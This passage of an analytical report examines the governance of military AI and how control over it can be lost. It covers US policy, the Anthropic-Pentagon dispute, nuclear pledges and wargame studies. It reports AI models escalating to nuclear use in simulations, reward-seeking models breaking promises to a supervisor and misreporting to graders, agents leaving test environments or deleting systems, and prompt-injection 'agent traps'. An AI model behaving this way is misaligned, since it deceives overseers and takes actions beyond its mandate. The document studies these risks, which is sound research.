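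The requirement still seems to be in force, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" it. The Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement in April, and a Pentagon official cited the directive as current policy in June. The same official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That assurance is stricter than the directive, which does not require a human in the loop.

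Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) said the revision could radically change the American approach. Horowitz was less concerned, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. CSIS wants the directive to treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring it under the review. Had this been in place before the strike on Minab, it might have given someone a formal reason to ask how Maven handled old records.

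### Congress and the Kelly proposal

The Pentagon can change or withdraw its directive whenever it wants, so several members of Congress have tried to turn parts of it into law. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial portions of the bill in the draft 2027 defence bill it finished on 10 June. Most of the wording came from a similar bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

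The draft would require the Pentagon to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also write the senior review into law. Systems would have to record how they selected targets and allow people to supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses.

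This is more specific than the directive, though it still leaves open what human judgment involves. If every weapon had to allow intervention throughout an attack, the Pentagon could not use drones that keep hunting for targets after the enemy jams their radio links. But the draft also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to make the most of them, so its drafters probably did not intend to ban such drones. Whoever applies the law would have to decide whether a person who has lost contact with a drone still counts as supervising it.

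The draft would also be difficult to enforce. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

Kelly's proposal has survived in committee but has not become law. The House committee's version would only require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it revises the directive. Congress was still working on the defence bill on 3 December, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026).

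### Britain, China, Russia and the UN talks

Other military powers have their own policies, and most allow as much discretion as the American one. Britain's policy, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry said this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or simply setting the limits within which it operates. According to reports, Britain may relax its practice of having people select targets. The written policy would already allow this, though it would be a large change for the crews involved.

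China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines them very narrowly. In the paper it submitted to the UN talks that year, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without any human control throughout its mission, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A drone that hunts tanks by itself but has an off switch would fall outside the definition. The proposed ban also did not cover development.

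Russia opposes a new treaty and argues that the existing law of war is enough. It accepts that people should keep control of weapons, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for more talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

The United States does not support a ban either. In 2023 it issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban before such weapons spread.

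States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. They nevertheless agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

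How a text defines autonomous weapons may matter as much as whether it is legally binding. A binding ban on weapons that meet all of China's criteria would change very little. A non-binding text that set limits on search areas, duration and human targets could influence what armies buy, at least among governments that care about their reputation. Either would leave national ministries to write the detailed rules, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

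### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. Britain and France, like the United States, committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of the actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia has made no comparable public pledge.

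These are political promises, which a later government can drop. In October 2024 the Biden administration went a little further, with a framework that barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human from decisions about nuclear use. The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded along with "associated guidance". That guidance presumably included the framework, so the ban has probably lapsed, though this does not mean that anyone plans to automate a launch.

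The Senate committee's draft would put a similar rule into law. It prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left it out.

A president could comply with the draft rule and still depend heavily on AI. Suppose software reports that forty missiles are on their way, recommends three responses, and predicts that the country's own missiles will be destroyed in ten minutes. The president would still make the decision, but would base it on a warning and options that nobody may have time to check. The American and British promises are somewhat broader because they also cover actions critical to informing the decision, though how much of the warning system they cover is open to interpretation.

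### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to set limits through its contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic says national security agencies used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. US forces reportedly also used it in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

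The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) traces the dispute to questions Anthropic reportedly asked about how the military was using Claude. Pentagon officials worried the company might object to some uses and try to restrict them. Hegseth had instructed the department on 9 January to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

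Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policy but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical for national defence, but he argued that current AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth had the company designated a supply-chain risk, barred defence contractors from working with it and gave the military up to six months to switch to other products. He soon signed an agreement with OpenAI.

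The Pentagon argued that commanders need to know that software their soldiers depend on will work in the middle of an operation, whatever its maker thinks of that operation. Trump's memorandum later made this a general policy. It tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that their personnel rely on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

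Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on separate legal powers (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). An appeals court upheld one designation, but in August a federal judge in California found the other illegal, calling it "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

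On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and there is no public sign that the ruling has been overturned.

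The dispute was partly about fully autonomous weapons, but the Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, inside an autonomous weapon. Claude's known military use was in decision support, which Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons did not cover. Even if the company had won the argument completely, analysts could have kept using Claude to find targets in Iran as they had before.

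"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because no US law bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that regulates them. A supplier that accepts the phrase relies mainly on the law of war and the Pentagon's own policies.

### Supplier, ministry or legislature

Suppliers know things about their models that a ministry may not, especially how the models fail. If a company believes its model can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, officials should want to know before they buy it. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, which tests could in principle settle. An objection to mass surveillance is different, because the surveillance may be morally wrong even if the software works perfectly, and a company has no special expertise on that question.

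Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and a company may drop its limits for a large enough contract. Its limits also hold only until a rival is willing to do the work without them. After OpenAI's agreement, Anthropic's refusal had more effect on which company's software the Pentagon would use than on what the Pentagon could do.

A government has good reason to forbid a supplier from disabling a system during a war, because that could get soldiers killed. But a supplier that states its conditions before signing a contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. If the government can punish suppliers for that too, others will be less willing to admit that their models are not ready.

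A defence ministry is better placed to set detailed limits because it knows the missions, has access to secret intelligence and can run realistic tests. Its ministers also answer to an elected government. But the Pentagon wants the weapons, reviews them, can waive the review and keeps the results secret, so outsiders are unlikely to notice if it sets the standard too low.

Legislators can bind both the defense ministry and its suppliers, and their rules survive a change of minister. But legislators are too slow and know too little to decide how long a drone may search a given valley. They could instead set the few requirements that should not depend on who runs the ministry, such as independent tests, records of every failure, prompt notice of waivers and a human decision before any nuclear launch. The ministry would then write the limits for each weapon, and suppliers would have to disclose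 known faults but could decline the work. This seems the most sensible division, although it depends on legislators reading the reports and being willing to withhold money when the ministry's answers are poor.

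## What it means to lose control of a military AI system

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 treats control as the ability to monitor and correct an AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) instead define it as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

A goal in this sense is a state of the world that somebody wants, such as a bridge still standing at dawn. It must be possible but not inevitable, because wanting an inevitable event, such as the sunrise, does not give anyone control over it. A person or group, such as a brigade headquarters, sets the goal and pursues it through a system, which can include soldiers, radios and vehicles as well as software.

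Control therefore depends on whose goal is at stake and at what level. If three of a brigade's twelve drones crash and the other nine stop the enemy's counterattack, the brigade has lost control of three drones but still controls the battle. A commander can also lose control when the drones stay within every limit, as they did in the earlier example, where they attacked refugees in captured carriers. The commander presumably wanted to stop a counterattack without killing civilians, and could not achieve that through those drones.

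The definition is very broad. It covers a commander whose drones all work perfectly but who fails to achieve a goal because the enemy has a larger army, and few people would call that losing control of AI. For military AI, it is more useful to ask whether the responsible people can still set, change and reliably achieve their goals through the system. This test excludes most ordinary defeats, although cases where an enemy wins by overloading the system are harder to classify.

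### Four requirements, and how a drone unit could fail them

Chin and colleagues argue that control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. Their system must have a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. It must have enough capacity to deal with disturbances. Its parts must pursue compatible goals.

The brigade would fail the first requirement if jamming kept it from recalling its twelve drones after a ceasefire. Spending a lot on an AI system can have a similar effect more slowly, by making an organisation reluctant to adopt goals the system can't serve. For example, an army with thousands of tank-hunting drones may keep looking for tanks after infantry have become the main threat.

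Each stage of the cycle can fail. A drone's camera may be too coarse to show a white flag. Its software may detect an object but not work out what it is. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but failed to classify her as a pedestrian. Even if the software correctly breaks off an attack, a stuck rudder may keep the drone on course. The cycle must also run often enough. A drone that photographs a road junction every three minutes will miss a lorry that crosses between pictures.

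The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the third requirement "requisite variety". A heating system that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard, and a drone unit with twelve warheads has none left after hitting twelve decoys. Control also depends on whether a force can use the capacity it has. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during office hours, so it had to call on the French and Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours.

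Incompatible goals often come from a poor measure of success. If the drones' software counts vehicles hit, it may favour parked lorries over the one tank that threatens the brigade. Similarly, the American bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff for the number of accounts each customer held, and staff allegedly opened fake ones. Parts of a force can also interfere with each other, as when a team jamming the enemy's radios cuts the links to its own brigade's drones.

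Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Stricter rules, for example, keep the drones closer to the commander's goals but make them less able to respond to surprises.

### The narrower definition

Many AI researchers use "loss of control" only when a system escapes human oversight. Chin and colleagues quote a definition that covers "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

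The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 do not meet this definition, because Patriot is not a general-purpose AI. Cases where an officer approves whatever is on the screen do not meet it either. An AI agent that switched off the log of its own actions would meet it, even if it was still doing exactly the staff work its officers wanted, because they would have lost oversight of it.

The narrower definition helps identify failures that would be hard to undo. A drone that doesn't respond to a recall order may kill people, but it runs out of fuel within hours. An agent that copied itself to other computers might do less harm on the first day but be much harder to stop. But a military that investigated only escapes from oversight would overlook the Patriot deaths and probably the strike on the school at Minab, so it needs the broader definition as well.

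### Malfunction

People can lose control of a military AI system in five ways: it malfunctions, it and an opposing system interact quickly, an enemy captures it, people gradually surrender their judgment to it, or it pursues aims of its own. Having a human in or on the loop protects much better against some of these than against others.

All kinds of systems malfunction, but in different ways. Fixed-function weapons follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. They can still kill the wrong people, as Patriot did, but engineers can usually find the rule that caused the error. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe older weapons such as the radar-hunting Harpy as predictable because their tracking functions are simple.

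Learned target recognition is harder to predict because engineers train the software on examples instead of writing the rules. Its accuracy can drop sharply in surroundings that differ from the training data, even if a person would consider the differences irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Tuning can make this worse. If engineers repeatedly adjust a weapon to do well in tests in temperate Europe, it may do badly in tropical places, even though its original training data included them. These examples illustrate a well-documented weakness of machine learning and are not reports of accidents in combat.

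A model can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a pneumonia-diagnosis program that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. A target recogniser could similarly learn to look for muddy fields if most of the tanks in its training photographs stood in them, and it would still pass any test that used similar photographs.

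General-purpose agents can damage systems because they have permission to change them. According to Chin and colleagues, an AI agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote an Amazon cloud environment in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours.

A human in the loop is a good safeguard against a malfunction before launch, at least if that person has independent evidence about the target. A human on the loop has to notice the error while there is still time to veto the attack, and the stop command must still work.

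### Fast interaction between opposing systems

Even without modern AI, two systems can each work as designed and still produce a result neither side wants. Chin and colleagues cite two Amazon sellers whose pricing programs kept reacting to each other until a book cost more than $23 million. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms entered a similar feedback loop and briefly crashed the US stock market.

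Some simple mathematics shows when such a spiral grows. Suppose two armies have automated border defences. Army A launches *a* drones for every drone it detects from army B, and B launches *b* for every drone it detects from A. If A starts with 10 drones, the size of its launch after *n* rounds is

10 × (a × b)ⁿ

If both armies respond with 20% more drones than they face, a × b = 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. After seven rounds, which take 28 seconds at four seconds a round, A launches about 128 drones at once. But if B responds with only 0.7 drones for each one it detects, a × b is 0.84 and the exchange dies down, even though A's settings haven't changed. One side can therefore stop the escalation by itself, if it can risk sending fewer drones than it faces.

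A human in the loop on either side would interrupt the spiral, because that side's army would not respond until somebody approved the response. That army would also be slower to defend itself against a real attack. A human on the loop would have less than half a minute to realise that the two systems were reacting to each other. The best examples of this route come from commerce, and it is uncertain how often armed forces will connect sensors to weapons so directly.

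People can also cause escalation while trying to regain control. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI border surveillance becomes unreliable. The government sends combat-ready troops to fill the gap, and the neighbouring country mistakes them for an invasion force.

### AI advisers in simulated crises

Escalation can also build up over days as leaders respond to each other's moves. Several researchers have used wargames to test whether AI models would make this worse, including in two 2024 studies of models that are now several generations old. In the first, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although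 peaceful actions were more common. In the second, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games, the models led fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

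Models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached strategic nuclear threats. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. No model gave in or withdrew.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost them all. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply when it faced defeat and won 75% of them. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games might have judged the model safe.

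Payne also built in accidents, in which the game replaced a side's move with a more aggressive one and notified only that side. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 twice started an all-out nuclear war by accident after choosing a less extreme nuclear option.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found much less nuclear use. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use, but nuclear use alone was always below 2%.

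Repetition explains part of the difference between the two studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

That is still only half of what Payne found. The rest probably comes from features of the game, such as an opponent who hits back, a winner and a loser, and the accidents. Neither study shows how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real government. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. Jensen and colleagues did not compare the models with human experts, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as consulting an ally or asking for more information.

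The inconsistency of the answers may matter more to a headquarters than the averages. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Small changes to the question also affected the models' answers. When the researchers added that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points, and two other models' rates rose by about 4 points. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion, including Claude Opus 4.7, the least escalatory of them. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend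 Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

A leader who receives such advice is still in the loop and can reject it. This is a strong safeguard against one wild recommendation, but a weaker one if staff present the recommendation as one of three reasonable options or keep asking the model until it gives the answer they want.

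### Capture by an enemy

An enemy who takes over a weapon system can use it for their own goals. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, infected the computers that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and physically damaged the centrifuges. It contained no known AI. Analysts found that it could also play back recordings of normal readings to hide the problem from operators.

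Attackers can also exploit AI agents, because an agent reads web pages, messages and files and may follow instructions hidden in them. Chin and colleagues cite research on these "agent traps". An attacker might not need to break into a military network if the network's agents read a document the attacker wrote. Schneider expects enemies in wartime to target the models, their training data and the people who use them.

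Human approval helps only if the enemy has not also compromised the information the human relies on. An officer who would refuse to fire on a friendly column may approve the strike if a hacked display shows the column as hostile. A supervisor on the loop can be deceived in the same way, and also needs a stop command that the enemy can't block. Separate sensors and a separate communications link would help, because they would give the human independent ways to check the display and stop the system.

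### The gradual surrender of judgment

People can also lose control when the software works and nobody attacks it. Staff who once checked its recommendations may stop doing so because of automation bias, and after a few years they may no longer know how to do the work themselves. They could still officially switch the software off, but their headquarters could not function without it.

Chin and colleagues think that relying too heavily on AI is especially dangerous for high-level decisions, because mistakes in them are hard to prove at the time and for long afterwards. Video may reveal within minutes that a drone has hit the wrong lorry, but if a government relies too heavily on software when deciding whether to go to war, it may take years to find out that the advice was bad. Chin and colleagues cite Erskine and Miller, who argue that AI systems can already influence such decisions.

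The evidence is strong for the short term and much weaker for the long term. Experiments show that people follow bad advice within minutes, and Patriot crews had learned to trust their software. Chin and colleagues also cite research linking long use of AI to weaker decision-making skills. But these findings do not establish that a general staff would lose its ability to plan after ten years of using AI, and nobody has yet used current AI models for that long.

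A human in the loop is no safeguard here, because the human's own judgment is getting worse. A human on the loop may lose the skill even faster, because they have fewer decisions to practise on. Regular exercises without the software would probably help more. If a staff needs two days to plan by hand what took it one day the year before, its commander has some warning that its skills are declining.

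### A system with aims of its own

A system has an aim, as the term is used here, if it consistently steers towards some result, whether or not it is conscious. Training may give a model a different aim from the one its developers intended, and this could go unnoticed if the two aims usually lead to the same behaviour.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores the model's answers and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model may learn to do the task well or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency reward-seeking and found a way to measure it.

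They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents which said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although they needed that tool to finish the task. The measure was

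gap = promises broken when the grader rewards finishing − promises broken when the grader rewards honesty

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more likely to go against its developers' wishes when it believed the grader would reward it. In a separate experiment on coding style, the researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points.

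*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives a simpler example. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

These results show that ordinary training to improve a model's abilities can produce an aim that its developers did not choose. They come from unfinished models, mostly in coding tasks, and the researchers deliberately gave the models false beliefs. They do not show that released models behave this way to the same degree, or that any model seeks power. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. They doubt that standard safety training will remove it, because a model that seeks reward and one that does what its developers want can behave identically whenever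 someone is grading them.

There is also some evidence of models disobeying people in simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which nuclear strikes occurred contrary to a supervisor's commands. AI agents have left test environments, according to Newpost.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), though this alone does not show that they had aims of their own.

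Højmark and colleagues' definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a model after its release. In a headquarters, the officer who approves targets could play the same role. A reward-seeking model might then learn to write target files that officers approve, even when the targets are wrong. It could leave out a photograph that contradicts the file or describe a doubtful source as reliable. A human in the loop could still prevent an attack, but would need evidence from a source other than the model. A human on the loop would be less useful against a model that behaved well only while someone was watching. Testing is also less reassuring than usual, because such a model does well in tests.

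### What the evidence covers

Evidence about one kind of system often does not apply to another. For example, we can learn little about Phalanx from a language model that breaks promises, or about the goals an AI agent might pursue from Patriot's mistakes. The table lists the best evidence for each combination.

| Route | Fixed-function weapons | Learned target recognition | General-purpose models and agents |
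|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Deaths in combat (Patriot) | Known weakness in unfamiliar surroundings | Outages in civilian use |
| Fast interaction | Trading and pricing programs, not weapons | Mostly scenarios | Escalation in wargames, at a slower pace |
| Capture | Industrial machinery (Stuxnet) | Plausible, by deceiving the sensors | Research on agent traps |
| Surrender of judgment | Patriot crews' trust in their software | Allegations about Lavender | Experiments, such as the trial with doctors |
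| Aims of its own | Does not apply | Learned shortcuts, but no plans | Reward-seeking during training |

A system that has learned a shortcut is less worrying than one that pursues an aim. A recogniser that looks for muddy fields will make mistakes, but an agent that plans over many steps could also try to hide its mistakes and find another way to hit a target after somebody has stopped it.

A single system can also combine these categories. A headquarters might use an agent to assign targets to drones that have learned to recognize targets, and those drones might carry a simple fixed-function fuse. The drones could carry out the agent's aims even though they would have none of their own.

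### Do takeover scenarios fit present weapons?

Sceptics have a good argument against the most dramatic loss-of-control scenarios. A loitering munition carries one warhead and enough fuel or battery power for a few hours. It can't build a replacement, get help or copy itself to another drone. If it stops responding to its operator, the result may be tragic, but the rest of the army still obeys orders. Even a swarm needs people to charge, arm and launch it.

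Schneider argues that the main danger is human overconfidence. After the First World War, some scholars blamed railways and telegraphs for a war they thought nobody had wanted. Schneider replies that people chose to build the arsenals and leaders such as Kaiser Wilhelm believed they could win with them. On this view, talk of machines escaping control distracts from the officials who buy unreliable software and the commanders who trust it too much.

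Much of this is right, but it is mainly an argument against the narrow definition. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Malfunction, fast interaction, capture and surrender of judgment do not require a machine with its own goals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that definitions based on "full autonomy" or "superhuman learning" leave out most of the systems that armed forces already use or will soon have. A government that regulated only weapons capable of a takeover would therefore leave almost all of these systems unregulated.

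The sceptics' argument is also stronger for munitions than for agents. An agent on a military network does not run out of fuel, and it may have access to files, messages and other programs. It still needs permissions that people can refuse or withdraw, which is a good reason to limit them. The risk would be greatest if one agent chose the targets, assigned the drones and wrote the reports that supervisors read, because the supervisors would then depend on the agent's own reports to decide when to stop it. No armed force has publicly said that it has given a single agent all three jobs.

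## How commanders control soldiers and how that control fails

Supervisors who depend on an AI agent's own reports have a problem that armies had long before computers. A general learns about a battle largely from the officers fighting it, and they may hide a mistake, exaggerate a danger or fail to mention an order they ignored. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal wants an agent to act on its behalf, but the agent has other aims and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. In this sense, "agent" means a person or organisation, not a computer program.

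According to *Who Can Keep the Peace?*, a study of insurgent groups, every armed organisation wants fighters who start and stop fighting when ordered. Training, pay and prisons all help, but none guarantees both.

### Why soldiers obey

In *Armed servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver treats civilian leaders as the principal and the armed forces as their agent. He says the armed forces "work" when they diligently do what the civilians want and "shirk" when they do anything else. A general who fights hard to win a battle that the president told him not to fight is therefore shirking.

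*Agency Theory*, an article that tests Feaver's ideas against African experience, explains that civilians want an army to protect them from enemies, but also want to keep making the important decisions themselves, including which ones to leave to the generals. An army could defend the country brilliantly and still fail civilians by taking those decisions away from them. Feaver thinks civilian control matters even when the generals know better, because civilians in a democracy "have the right to be wrong".

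Feaver assumes that soldiers value their honour, dislike policies that risk their lives needlessly, prefer to fight with overwhelming force and want civilians to leave them alone. Their sense of honour usually makes them more willing to obey, but the other preferences may not. Soldiers also know more about war than the civilians who direct them. A general who dislikes a proposed operation can say it needs 200,000 troops, and few ministers could tell whether that was true.

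In Feaver's account, obedience depends heavily on whether soldiers expect their masters to catch and punish them. In simplified form, a soldier shirks if

gain from shirking > chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × cost of punishment

Suppose an officer has orders to lead a dangerous night patrol. He could instead hide his platoon behind a hill and radio in false positions, as some American units did in Vietnam. Say avoiding the patrol is a gain of 10 to him and punishment is a loss of 50. If he has a 10% chance of being caught, and his superiors punish half of those they catch, his expected loss from hiding is 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5. That is less than the gain of 10, so he hides. If the army gives him a radio that reports its own location, the chance of being caught might rise to 90% and the expected loss to 22.5, so he goes on the patrol.

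Feaver does not assume that punishment follows detection, though economists often do. An army has weapons, so its masters may not dare to punish it, and attempts to discipline officers have set off coups.

A commander can also lower the left-hand side of the formula, which is what the officer gains by hiding. If the officer believes that the patrol protects people he cares about, he gains less by hiding and may patrol even when nobody is watching.

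### The commander's dilemma

Commanders also face a difficulty that ordinary employers don't, because soldiers have to be willing to kill. *The commander's dilemma* (Hoover Green, 2016) describes a conflict between commanders' need to build a force capable of "swift, unhesitating violence" and their need to control how much violence it uses, of what kind and against whom. Training that overcomes a recruit's reluctance to shoot may also make him more likely to beat a prisoner.

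Amelia Hoover Green first noticed the problem while interviewing military officers and lawyers in El Salvador, as she explained in Drexel University's *The Commander's Dilemma* (2019). Commanders have a selfish reason to care about it, since armed groups that use violence indiscriminately generally lose. She distinguishes the amount of violence from its "repertoire", the types a group commonly uses. Two groups may kill the same number of villagers while only one also rapes and tortures. Most civilian victims of war survive, so counting deaths leaves out much of what undisciplined fighters do.

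Using evidence from El Salvador's civil war, Hoover Green (2013) argues that rewards and punishments are not enough to control fighters, and that commanders do better when they bring the fighters' preferences into line with their own. Her main remedy is political education, meaning detailed teaching about what the war is for, not just a slogan about democracy. In a 2016 article, she compared reports of rape by rebel forces in many countries, looked closely at armed groups in El Salvador, and found preliminary support for the idea that groups with strong political education use fewer types of violence.

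The evidence is limited because victims report rape more readily in some wars than in others, and because a group that runs regular classes is probably better organised in other ways too. The content of the classes must also matter, since a commander can use them to teach fighters that a whole people is the enemy.

### Soldiers who do less than ordered

Soldiers can escape control by doing less than their orders require, by doing more, by rebelling together over a grievance, or by seizing power.

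Shirking happens at every rank. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) argue that Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, was clearly insubordinate when he blocked President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces. Powell still served out his term, which supports Feaver's point that detection does not always lead to punishment. A general is supposed to warn a president about a bad plan, and it can be hard to say when warning becomes obstruction.

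Control also fails in the lower ranks when soldiers desert. American military courts convicted about 21,000 people of desertion during the Second World War and sentenced 49 of them to death. The army executed only one, Private Eddie Slovik, in January 1945. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders, such as those given at My Lai in Vietnam, so refusal is not always a failure of control.

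### Soldiers who do more than ordered

Bessner and Lorber's other case is General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea. In October 1950 MacArthur sent American troops towards the Chinese border, although his instructions reserved that area for Korean soldiers. The following March he publicly threatened China while President Truman was preparing to propose talks. Truman dismissed him on 11 April 1951, almost six months after the troops went north. MacArthur was a national hero, so punishing him hurt Truman politically.

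Junior officers can exceed their orders just as disastrously. On 18 September 1931, officers in Japan's army of roughly 10,000 men in Manchuria blew up a section of railway, blamed Chinese soldiers and used the explosion as a pretext to conquer the region. The cabinet in Tokyo tried to limit the fighting but failed.

Small units can evade control without their commanders knowing. In 2020 an Australian inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton reported credible information that 25 soldiers, mostly from the special forces, had taken part in the unlawful killing of 39 people in Afghanistan. None of these killings happened in the heat of battle. Some soldiers had put weapons or radios beside bodies so that photographs would show a lawful target. This was a severe principal-agent problem, because the soldiers' superiors relied on those photographs and on the patrols' own reports.

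### Soldiers who mutiny

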